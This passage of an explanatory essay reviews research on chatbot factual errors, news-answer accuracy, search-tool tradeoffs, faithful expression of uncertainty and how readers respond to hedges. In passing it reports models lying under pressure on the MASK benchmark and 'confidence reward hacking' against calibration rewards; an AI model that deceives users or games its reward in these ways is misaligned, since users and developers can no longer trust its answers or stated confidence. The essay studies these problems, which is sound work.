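Outside graders have reported much higher error rates. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" in 14 languages and collected about 3,000 responses. Journalists then judged the responses without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW, Germany's international broadcaster. They assessed accuracy, sourcing and whether a response presented opinion as fact, among other criteria.

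The EBU and BBC report found a significant problem in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31%, and some of these responses attributed a false claim to a news organisation. Library Learning Space, a news site for librarians, reports that 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 81% had at least one problem, including minor ones.

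The 45% figure is therefore not the share of responses that were false. It was also raised by Gemini, which had significant problems in 76% of its responses, mostly with sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the responses, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of theirs. The assistants had also improved. On questions about BBC news, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the later study.

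Even the 20% for major accuracy problems is far above OpenAI's figures, and several differences could explain the gap. OpenAI counted individual claims for GPT-5.2, while the journalists judged whole responses. The news study also tested earlier versions of the products, and news changes quickly. A fact-checker that only checks whether a claim is true can also miss a false attribution that a journalist would notice. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study lists invented links and incorrect attributions among the common faults. These faults are especially bad in a system with search, because people use the sources to check the answer.

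The study shows that access to the web was not enough to make these assistants reliable about news in 2025. It didn't compare them with versions that couldn't search, so it doesn't show whether search helped.

### Storage and control

Yona and colleagues accept that tools solve what they call the storage problem, because a model no longer has to encode every fact. They argue that tools replace it with a control problem. A model has to judge when its own knowledge is good enough, when to search, when to stop, and how much to trust what it finds. These decisions depend on how uncertain the model is, so Yona and colleagues conclude that a model needs to recognise its own uncertainty even more when it has tools.

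Yona and colleagues also argue that ordinary tests hide this problem. If a test scores only the final answer, a model can do well by searching for everything, even if it cannot distinguish the questions it could answer correctly without searching. The weakness appears only when the search fails or returns something misleading. OpenAI's tests with broken browsing tools support this. o3's answers were much more accurate with working tools than with none, but when the tools were broken, most of its replies were misleading. Yona and colleagues want tests that penalise a model for looking up facts it could already supply correctly, or for relying on a source that conflicts with its knowledge, even if the final answer is right.

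The proposal has trouble with errors that a model makes consistently, like Gemma's about who makes the Volvo B58. A model that searched only when its answers conflicted would often keep such an error, although a quick search would probably correct it. Outdated facts raise a similar problem. If a model has stored the name of last year's prime minister and a news page names a successor, the page is right, and a test shouldn't penalise the model for trusting it.

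A developer could make the model search every time instead of letting it decide whether to. This would catch some confident errors and may well be the best policy for simple factual questions. But in the test by Xie and colleagues, giving models a search tool doubled the average cost per correct response, even though they could choose not to use it. o4-mini-deep-research, an OpenAI system designed for long investigations, cost 221 times as much per correct response as GPT-4o-mini without search, which would be far too much to spend on most people's questions.

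More searching also stops helping fairly soon. Xie and colleagues raised the maximum number of searches for o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search and stopped improving at around seven. But it kept getting worse at declining unanswerable questions, so even a system that always searches has to decide when to stop.

Better instructions can help models decline unanswerable questions. When Xie and colleagues told six models that declining was acceptable, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. The cost per correct response also fell by about a quarter. Giving examples of good abstentions worked slightly better, raising correct abstentions to 63.4%. These tradeoffs are worthwhile for most purposes, though the models still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable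 questions.

Always searching therefore solves part of the control problem and is often worth the money, but the model must still decide whether to rely on what it finds. A model that always relies on the page will repeat hoaxes, and one that always relies on its memory gains nothing from searching. When the two conflict, the model needs some estimate of how reliable each is. Yona and colleagues make a stronger case on this point than on unnecessary searches, which mostly waste money.

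### Answers that software can check

For some questions, software can check an answer without judging whether a web page is trustworthy. A model can then propose an answer, run the check, and decline to answer if the proposal fails. With a perfect checker, it would never withhold a correct answer.

If a regulator publishes a register of orphan drugs, software can look up a drug and copy its date exactly. The answer will be right unless the register is wrong or the model looked up a different drug with a similar name. Checking also helps with references. GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong, according to a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress. A search of an academic database would catch most references to papers that don't exist, but it wouldn't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it.

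A calculator will always add 14159 and 26535 correctly, while a model working from its parameters may not. But a model that uses a calculator still has to choose the right calculation. Suppose a shop takes 20% off a £100 coat and then another 20% off the reduced price. If the model adds the discounts and uses the calculator to find 60% of £100, the calculator will correctly return £60, but the coat costs £64.

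Developers can run code on test cases and reject it if any output is wrong. Passing guarantees only that the code works on those cases. For example, a program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year gives the right answers for 2000, 2023 and 2024, so it would pass a test of those three years. But it gives the wrong answer for 2100, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

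Small gaps in a set of tests matter most when the model is usually wrong. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct, and all of these pass the tests, along with 2% of the incorrect ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 18 incorrect ones will pass, so about 15% of the programs that pass are wrong. If half of the model's programs were correct, 500 correct ones and 10 incorrect ones would pass the same tests, and only about 2% of those that pass would be wrong. A checker that works well for a strong model can therefore work poorly for a weak one, or for the same model on harder tasks.

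Mathematical proofs allow the strongest guarantee. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language against fixed rules of logic. No program can decide in every case whether one statement follows from another, but a program can check a finished proof because the proof already contains the steps. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the assumptions, barring a bug in the core of the checker. This holds whether a mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof.

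The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may not be what anyone meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Suppose a model translates this as "for every even number n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n". This looks similar but is trivial to prove. Let p and q both be 4. Since 4 isn't prime, the condition after "if" is false, and in formal logic that makes the whole "if" statement true. A proof assistant would correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. Someone who understands the problem still has to read the formal statement, but this is often only a few lines long, while the proof may run to thousands.

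## Expressing uncertainty honestly as a training goal

Most factual questions can't be settled by a proof checker or an official register, so a model's answer may often be wrong. If the model can only answer or abstain, it has to state some falsehoods or withhold some truths. Yona and colleagues propose that it should instead give the answer and say how sure it is, hedging any answer that it doesn't give consistently. They define hallucination narrowly, so a hedged error doesn't count as one. They compare such a model to a doctor whose patients trust her because she tells them which diagnoses she is certain of and which she is still testing, not because she knows everything.

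### Scoring one answer

The measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, and the 2026 paper restates it in an appendix. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question, and a second model, the judge, picks out each assertion in the reply.
2. The researchers ask the model the same question again, 20 times in the 2024 study.
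3. The judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the assertion. The model's intrinsic confidence is 1 minus that share.
4. The judge rates the assertion's decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give it on the strength of the wording alone.
5. The researchers compare the two numbers: faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all the assertions in the reply.

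Suppose a model replies "Adam Kalai was born on 15 June", and 20 more attempts give 15 June seven times, "in June" once and other dates 12 times. "In June" is vaguer than the first answer but doesn't contradict it, so there are 12 contradictions and the model's intrinsic confidence is 1 − 12/20, or 40%. The plain statement has a decisiveness of about 100%, so its faithfulness is 0.4. If the model had instead written "It might be 15 June, but I'm not sure", and the judge had rated that reply's decisiveness at 40%, its faithfulness would be 1. Both replies are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, but faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the date is correct. Needless hedging also lowers the score, so a model that gives the same date all 20 times but says it is only 50% sure scores 0.5.

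A model that is nearly always consistent could get a high average by never hedging. To prevent this, the researchers sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and average the ten results. They call this score cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). A model that never hedges gets about 0.5, because its faithfulness rises steadily from about 5% in the lowest band to about 95% in the highest.

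A model can score well above 0.5 on Yona and colleagues' measure even if its wording is independent of its confidence. They describe 0.5 as the score for such wording, but this is only true in general of a model that never hedges. Suppose a model puts "there's about an even chance that" before every answer. The gap between its wording and its confidence is at most 50 points and averages 25 over the ten confidence bands, so it scores about 0.75. Readers can't use this hedge to decide which answers to check. A score in the 0.7s is therefore not enough to show that a model's hedges vary with its confidence.

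### Why this isn't calibration

Calibration compares a model's stated confidence with how often its answers are true, while faithfulness compares it with how consistently the model gives the same answer to a question. If Gemma claims that BMW makes the Volvo B58 and names BMW in 19 of 20 attempts, the faithful wording is close to certain. But if only half of the answers Gemma gives that consistently are true, the calibrated wording is "there's an even chance".

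Yona, Aharoni and Geva argue for faithfulness with a thought experiment about a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy forums and repeats it every time. A calibrated version might have to express great uncertainty, which would misrepresent its own state. This seems right as a point about honesty, but most users would be better off with the misrepresentation because it would warn them. They also argue, more practically, that calibrated hedges are useful only if the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can't, it has to hedge everything equally, whereas it can always in principle report how consistent it is.

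In practice, how faithfully a model's wording reflects its confidence is only loosely related to how well calibrated that confidence is. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and correlated each model's cMFG, which measures faithful wording, with two measures of how poorly its intrinsic confidence was calibrated. In half of the 32 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.25 in magnitude. In nearly all the stronger correlations, wording was more faithful where confidence was less well calibrated. Two of the several methods they tried for improving calibration also made the wording much less faithful. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, GPT-4o-mini's cMFG fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and 0.21 with the other. Scores that low are hard to interpret, though, because a model that never hedges gets about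 0.5.

### Why the target should be within reach

To express uncertainty faithfully, a model only has to match its wording to its own behaviour, whereas avoiding every falsehood requires what it writes to match the world. If it would contradict an answer 40% of the time, it needs to detect this and choose a suitable phrase, whether or not the answer has a 60% chance of being true. Yona and colleagues therefore call the task a closed loop and consider it solvable in principle. The training data don't need to include correct answers, because a developer can work out the right hedge for a stranger's birthday by asking the model repeatedly, without knowing the birthday.

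Software could add hedges without further training by asking a model the same question 20 times and counting the contradictions. This would work with today's models, but it would cost about 20 times as much. Researchers want a model that picks the right hedge in a single attempt, and the argument doesn't show that this is possible. A model's parameters determine how often it would contradict itself, but it may not be able to work this out while writing one answer, especially if the answer follows a long chain of reasoning that could have gone differently. Experiments are needed to find out whether it can.

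### What 1,000 answers gain

In the earlier example, a model gave 1,000 answers: 400 at 95% confidence, 300 at 75% and 300 at 50%. Here are the results if it states everything plainly, if it withholds the less confident answers, and if it hedges them:

| Policy | Right, stated plainly | Right, hedged | Right, withheld | Wrong, stated plainly | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State everything plainly | 755 | 0 | 0 | 245 | 0 |
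| Give only the 95% group | 380 | 0 | 375 | 20 | 0 |
| Hedge everything below 95% | 380 | 375 | 0 | 20 | 225 |

Hedging keeps the 375 correct answers that the cautious model withholds. It leaves 20 hallucinations in the narrow sense, the same as abstention, but 245 factual errors in total, the same as without hedging. Neither hedging nor abstention removes the 20 errors the model makes at 95% confidence. Yona and colleagues call errors made with real confidence "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge will fix them.

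The count of 20 also depends on what qualifies as a hedge. "Probably" fairly describes the answers at 75%, but if a grader doesn't accept it as a hedge, the 75 errors in that group also count as hallucinations, and the total rises to 95.

Hedging still involves a trade-off between errors and lost answers. Someone who ignores every hedged answer loses the 375 correct ones that abstention would have withheld, and someone who believes them all accepts 225 errors. Hedging lets the reader make this choice instead of the model, which is an improvement when the reader knows how much harm an error would do or can check the answer. The size of the improvement depends on how readers respond to hedges.

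### Whether better models hedge better anyway

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five GPT and Gemini models on PopQA and on real users' questions. When asked only for an answer, the models never hedged, even though some of their answers varied a lot from one attempt to the next, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but adding examples of good hedging to the instructions brought the same model back down to 0.53. For two of the best combinations, the researchers also compared wording with confidence and found only a weak correlation. The models hedged some answers they gave consistently and plainly stated some they gave inconsistently.

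*MetaFaith* found similar results a year later. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Larger models did slightly better than smaller ones in the same family, but models with better general abilities often didn't do better. Tülu 3 was less likely to hedge than Llama 3.1, even when told to.

*The MASK Benchmark* had a similar result for a different kind of honesty. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and frontier models often lied under pressure. The benchmark first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. It has over 1,500 examples in six categories, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Some give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a false story. Others test whether it will stand by a falsehood it generated earlier.

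The models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. MASK also leaves out inconsistent answers, which matter most for faithful uncertainty. Still, both lines of research suggest that developers can't rely on models becoming honest simply by becoming more capable.

### Telling a model to reflect

The easiest method is to write better instructions. *MetaFaith* had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 20 versions of a standing instruction for other models. The most effective kind describes the model as very good at judging its own certainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. With this kind of instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 on PopQA, up from 0.57 with a plain request to express uncertainty. The largest gain in any model's average score across all ten question sets was 0.24. Human judges preferred the new replies to those from the plain request 83% of the time.

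Much of the gain came from the list of example phrases. The list alone, without the description of self-knowledge, took GPT-4o-mini to 0.68 or 0.69. Across the four models compared, it accounted for about half to three-quarters of the improvement. The rest may come from the model paying attention to its own uncertainty, or just from stronger encouragement to hedge. We can't tell which from a score of 0.75, because a model gets about that much by hedging everything equally.

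### Fine-tuning on a model's own disagreements

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, came closest to testing the feasibility argument as stated, because their training used no correct answers. They took 5,654 questions from PopQA and had a model answer each one ten times. They compared each answer with the other nine to estimate the model's confidence in it, and looked up a phrase for that level, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%. Another model then worked the phrase into the answer. They fine-tuned the original model on these edited answers so that it would learn to add the right phrase without answering ten times.

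Here are the results for OLMo 2 13B, an open model, on questions that weren't in the training data:

| Questions | cMFG, ordinary model | cMFG, asked to hedge | cMFG, fine-tuned | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 23.6% → 21.9% |
| Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 44.7% → 41.4% |
| TriviaQA | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 66.1% → 65.7% |

Fine-tuning on PopQA also helped with the other two sets, which differ from it in style and difficulty. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor. Two similar models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached 0.79 and 0.71 on PopQA.

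These scores aren't much higher than the 0.75 for a uniform hedge, but the fine-tuned model's replies show more clearly than the scores that it wasn't hedging uniformly. It used phrases from the whole scale, and it expressed different levels of confidence in different answers to the same question. For example, it called Woody Allen "very likely" as the director of *Anything Else* but rejected a less common answer as "almost impossible".

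Some of the replies are strange, however, because the scale translates a confidence of 10% or less as "impossible". Asked who directed a film, the model names somebody and adds that it's impossible. On PopQA, 54% of its replies were "impossible" or "almost impossible". "I don't know" would be a better reply to most of these questions, and calling a correct answer impossible is also false. The accuracy figures count any reply that contains the right name, apparently even if the reply denies it, so they may overstate how many usable answers hedging preserves.

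### Rewarding an accurate probability

Researchers can also have a model state its confidence as a number and reward it for getting the number right. They need a scoring rule, which turns a stated confidence and an outcome into a penalty. A scoring rule is proper if the average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.40 if it states 100%, so the model does best by stating 60%. If the gap were not squared, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%, so the rule would not be proper and the model would learn to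 exaggerate its confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and subtracted the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, its average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The reward for any answer is highest, at p², when q = p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. It also never loses by answering, since p² can't be negative. Under the rules with a fixed penalty for errors, by contrast, a model should abstain when p is low.

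Some proper rules fail in this formula. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises a model by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model honestly states 50%. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would do better by giving one. Models do exploit weaknesses in rewards of this general kind. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

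Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions that come with passages to read, after removing some of the necessary passages. Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, left an average gap of 37 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy. The combined reward reduced the gap to 3 points, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after ordinary training and 21 with the combined reward. On these sets, the combined reward also made the model's confidence better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.50 for ordinary training, but a strict limit on errors needs a much higher score.

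Others have developed the idea further. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to models that express confidence by choosing a token, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

All this training requires correct answers and targets calibration, so it isn't evidence that the closed-loop version works. One advantage it has over that version is that a proper scoring rule penalises a model for sounding certain about a misconception it repeats every time, whereas training on consistency teaches it to sound certain. The two approaches can overlap. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on hedges based on the models' own confidence and found that the resulting hedges were well calibrated, especially in answers with a single claim.

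### The latest method

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. The model first learns to give each sentence of its reply a confidence score, and is rewarded mainly when the scores match how consistently it makes those statements. A second model then turns the scores into hedges that suit the context, so a hospital and a quiz app could use the same trained model with different wording.

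During training, the model also predicts what share of its own numbers are faithful, meaning close to the measured confidence. The more accurate this prediction is, the more strongly training reinforces a reply that beats the group's average. Suppose two replies to a question both beat the average by 0.2, and 90% of the numbers in each are faithful. If the model predicted 90% for the first reply, the method doubles that reply's advantage to 0.4. If it predicted 40% for the second, the squared error of 0.25 reduces the multiplier from 2 to 1.75, which gives an advantage of 0.35. The idea is that a model that can judge how well it is doing will improve more easily.

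After training on one dataset, the models improved on ten tasks without losing accuracy. The method's largest gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 63%. On average, human judges preferred its hedges to those of the strongest alternative 96% of the time. The paper calls the sentences from Eikema and colleagues' earlier method unnatural and repetitive. It also says that metacognitive prompting lowers accuracy, although *MetaFaith*, which has the same first author, reported that such prompting largely preserved accuracy.

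The most successful method so far rewards correctness and calibration as well as faithfulness, because training for faithfulness alone can make calibration worse. This is sensible, but it requires known correct answers, so the results don't show how well a model can do using only information about itself.

### Errors that pass as faithful

An obvious objection is that the redefinition reduces hallucinations by changing what the word means. In the example, 245 factual errors become 20 hallucinations without the model learning anything. Yona and colleagues reply that they want developers to keep adding knowledge, and that hedging is for the gaps that remain. They also don't claim that a hedged error is true. This is a fair answer as long as developers report factual errors alongside hallucinations, because a company that reported only hallucinations could lower its count by adding "I think"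 to more of its model's sentences.

Repeated falsehoods are a bigger problem. Suppose that 60 of the 225 hedged errors in the example are misconceptions that the model repeats every time. A faithful model would state all 60 plainly, raising the number of confident errors from 20 to 80. Only 83% of its 460 plainly stated answers would be right, yet it would still be perfectly faithful. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues class these errors as honest mistakes too, but the model's consistency is little comfort to users who get a false answer.

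A developer could even make a model more faithful by training it to repeat the same answer. If DeepSeek-V3 were trained to answer "3 July" every time someone asked for Kalai's birthday, that answer would be faithful even without a hedge. Eikema and colleagues guarded against this by checking that fine-tuning barely changed how often their model gave each answer. Any test of faithful uncertainty should include a similar check, because changing a model's answers can produce the same score as changing its hedges.

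It's also debatable whether agreement between answers measures what a model believes. In the B58 example, Gemma's answers favoured BMW while a probe on its hidden states favoured Volvo. If the probe better reflects what the model has stored, a confident "BMW" matches the model's usual answer but misrepresents its knowledge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva say that researchers could use internal signals instead of repeated answers. But different signals can lead to different hedges, and nobody has established which one measures the model's real uncertainty.

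Even the measurements based on repetition vary. Eikema and colleagues sampled answers at random according to the model's probabilities, while *MetaFaith* used beam search, which looks for the most probable answers. *MetaFaith* also tried other measures of uncertainty but dropped them because they matched the models' wording poorly. That reason is questionable, because the study was supposed to measure the mismatch between wording and uncertainty.

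### Hedging without looking inward

A model could learn when to hedge without detecting its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something obscure. This rule would score well on PopQA, since models are usually less consistent about obscure things, but it would fail when the model knows an obscure person well. In Eikema and colleagues' experiments, the training transferred to other sets of questions, but the models could still have been following this rule, because obscurity is a useful clue there too.

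To test whether a model's hedges reflect its own uncertainty, researchers could compare two models that know different facts and see whether each one's hedges predict its own contradictions better than the other's. They could also teach a model one obscure fact and check that it stops hedging about that fact but not about similar ones. Yona and colleagues list cross-model comparisons among the possible tests, along with games that a model can win only by judging its own confidence. They accept that the problem is open, and the main results in this area don't resolve it.

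The training data raise another difficulty, called the bootstrapping paradox. Models rarely hedge on their own, so developers have to show them examples. But an example that says "I'm not sure" is right only while the model doesn't know the fact. If the model has since learned it, the example teaches false uncertainty. Likewise, a confident example teaches false confidence if the model doesn't know the fact. Reinforcement learning partly solves this, because the training by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues measures confidence on fresh answers as the model changes. Eikema and colleagues' labels describe the model at one moment, so a developer who later adds knowledge would have to make new ones. Seventeen or eighteen hours of work for a small model isn't a serious obstacle, but repeating the process for a frontier model after every update could be.

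Post-training can also distort the confidence that a model's hedges are supposed to report. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that models are well calibrated after pretraining but then become overconfident, as GPT-4 did. Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on one answer. The researchers would like models to express the uncertainty they had before post-training, but their measure uses samples from the finished model. If post-training has made a model repeat one guess, it scores well by sounding certain. They call for future work on training methods that preserve uncertainty.

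Post-training can at the same time improve how a model words its uncertainty. In *MetaFaith*, Tülu 3's average score with the best instructions rose from 0.52 to 0.55 over three stages of post-training. A developer who looked only at this score could miss that the model's confidence had become less informative.

A single number also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. Yona, Aharoni and Geva contrast a question about when a Harry Potter film came out, which could mean the premiere or the general release, with one about the first airline meal. Ideally, the model would specify which date it is giving for the film and admit that it isn't sure of the year for the meal. Software that only counts contradictions could add the same "possibly" to both answers.

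### Is it more tractable?

The claim that faithful uncertainty is more tractable than eliminating errors has good theoretical support. Anyone can calculate the target by asking a model the same question repeatedly, while no known signal perfectly separates a model's true statements from its false ones. The claim also has some experimental support from Eikema and colleagues, who weren't involved in the original proposal. They trained small models, without an answer key, to vary their hedges in a single attempt at a question, with little loss of accuracy.

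But their models had at most 13 billion parameters and answered short questions, and nobody would want the most common hedges in a real product. The later work covers more tasks and produces better hedges, but it also trains models on correct answers. Nobody has shown that a model detects its own uncertainty instead of relying on clues in the question, and the standard score is too high for models that hedge every answer equally.

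The goal is also easier because it is less ambitious. Even if a model's hedges perfectly reflected how consistent its answers were, they would identify its errors only as well as that consistency does. Semantic entropy, which measures much the same thing, often ranks a wrong answer as more reliable than a right one, so readers would still have an imperfect signal. A developer could already give readers that signal by asking the model each question 20 times, though this takes more computation.

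## What readers do with expressed uncertainty

Even a hedge that perfectly matches a model's uncertainty is useless if readers ignore it, and harmful if it leads them to reject a correct answer. Researchers have mostly studied how people respond to hedges by showing them a chatbot's answers with and without hedges and recording which ones they accept.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the US eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. One group worked without AI. The others saw eight answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four of them wrong. Everyone could search the web. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose at random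 which answers to hedge, so a hedge was not a clue to whether an answer was wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

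First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points, mainly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The effect of impersonal hedges was smaller and not statistically significant. But even with first-person hedges, people got more than half of the questions wrong when the AI did, compared with about a third for people without AI. (The group without AI also did best overall, but that says little about current systems, which are right much more than half the time.)

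The hedges seem to have helped by making people more careful in general, since random hedges can't point to the errors. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges. When the wrong answer had a hedge, the first-person group was right 52.0% of the time. People in this group also reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The experiment shows that hedges can prompt people to check, but not how much more people would gain from hedges that matched the AI's errors.

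### What readers take from wording and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. The 301 participants read GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 answers to exam questions, or GPT-4o-mini answers to trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, so these readers missed most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers to trust. Mark Steyvers calls this a "discrimination gap" in a notice from UC Irvine (2025).

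The researchers then varied how sure the model sounded ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and how much it wrote. Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty, as it should. It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help readers spot errors. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies of about nine words that gave only the answer and how sure the model was. A long explanation after "I'm not sure" may therefore undo some of the hedge's effect.

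To estimate the effect of hedges that match the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording did match. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on the exam questions, where participants also had to choose an answer, their choices were no more accurate. Across all the exam questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They were better able to tell when to doubt the model but had no better answer to give. Kim's participants could search the web, which probably explains why hedges improved their answers.

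According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), people broadly agree on what "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" mean, but translate negative phrases into numbers less precisely than positive ones. Percentages are more exact, though Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misread numerical uncertainty. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research from before chatbots in which showing percentages improved people's decisions, but says it is unclear which format works best for chatbots.

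### Confident errors and blanket warnings

People also learn from experience how far to trust a system's wording. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this with a game about obscure capital cities. Players saw how an AI began its answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the capital up later. They relied on the AI about 90% of the time when it sounded certain or used a plain statement such as "The answer is", and looked the capital up about 90% of the time when it hedged. This supports treating an unqualified falsehood as a confident one, since readers take it that way.

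Three new groups of 25 people then played 50 rounds, learning after each round whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking the answer up.

| Marvin's wording | Good choices in early rounds | Good choices in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong five times early on, then reliable | 76% | 86% |
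| Hedged five right answers early on, then reliable | 66% | 98% |

When the wording was reliable throughout, players chose well 97% of the time. After the wording became reliable, players who had seen needless hedges recovered completely, but those who had seen confident errors still made worse choices. They also relied on hedged answers more often than people in the first experiment had (9% versus 3%), although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

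A model that achieves faithful uncertainty still states its repeated misconceptions without hedging, and errors of that kind did lasting damage to trust in this study. The study was small, however, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. When the wording in the game was reliable, it separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which no real model's wording does. Thirty rounds also can't show how long distrust lasts in someone who uses a chatbot every day.

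General warnings have a different weakness. They apply equally to every answer, so they give people a reason to trust the model less but don't help them decide which answers to check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health information, and its results are consistent with this. The messages lowered every kind of trust the study measured, but people who saw them were no more confident about when to use a model, averaging 3.85 on a five-point scale compared with 3.97 for people who saw no message. The study did not measure how good their decisions were.

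### Whether people prefer confident answers

During post-training, developers often collect people's choices between pairs of replies and use them to train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's replies. If people dislike hedges, this process will teach the chatbot to avoid them.

Zhou and colleagues used an open reward model to score the openings of replies to questions about capitals. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices used to train the model showed a much weaker bias against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and in direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. People also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones such as "I'm certain". The reward model seems to have magnified the raters' small bias against hedging.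 Models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than confident phrases before training on human feedback and fewer afterwards.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the stronger claim that raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one. Zhou's counts don't establish this, because they don't separate the effect of a text's wording from that of its quality. People and models tend to hedge when they know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts for being worse.

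Kim's experiment is better evidence of a preference, since the answers were identical apart from the hedges. People's willingness to use the system averaged 3.25 out of 5 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person ones. One participant called the system "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges didn't reduce willingness (3.36), but they did less to improve accuracy than first-person hedges. A developer who chose among the three versions only by people's willingness to use them would therefore reject the one that helped people most.

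But that system hedged half of its answers at random, and people might tolerate hedges better if they were rarer and usually justified. In *MetaFaith* and the later work by Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, human judges preferred the new hedges to other attempts at hedging, so their votes don't show that people prefer hedges to plain answers.

### Would refusals drive users away?

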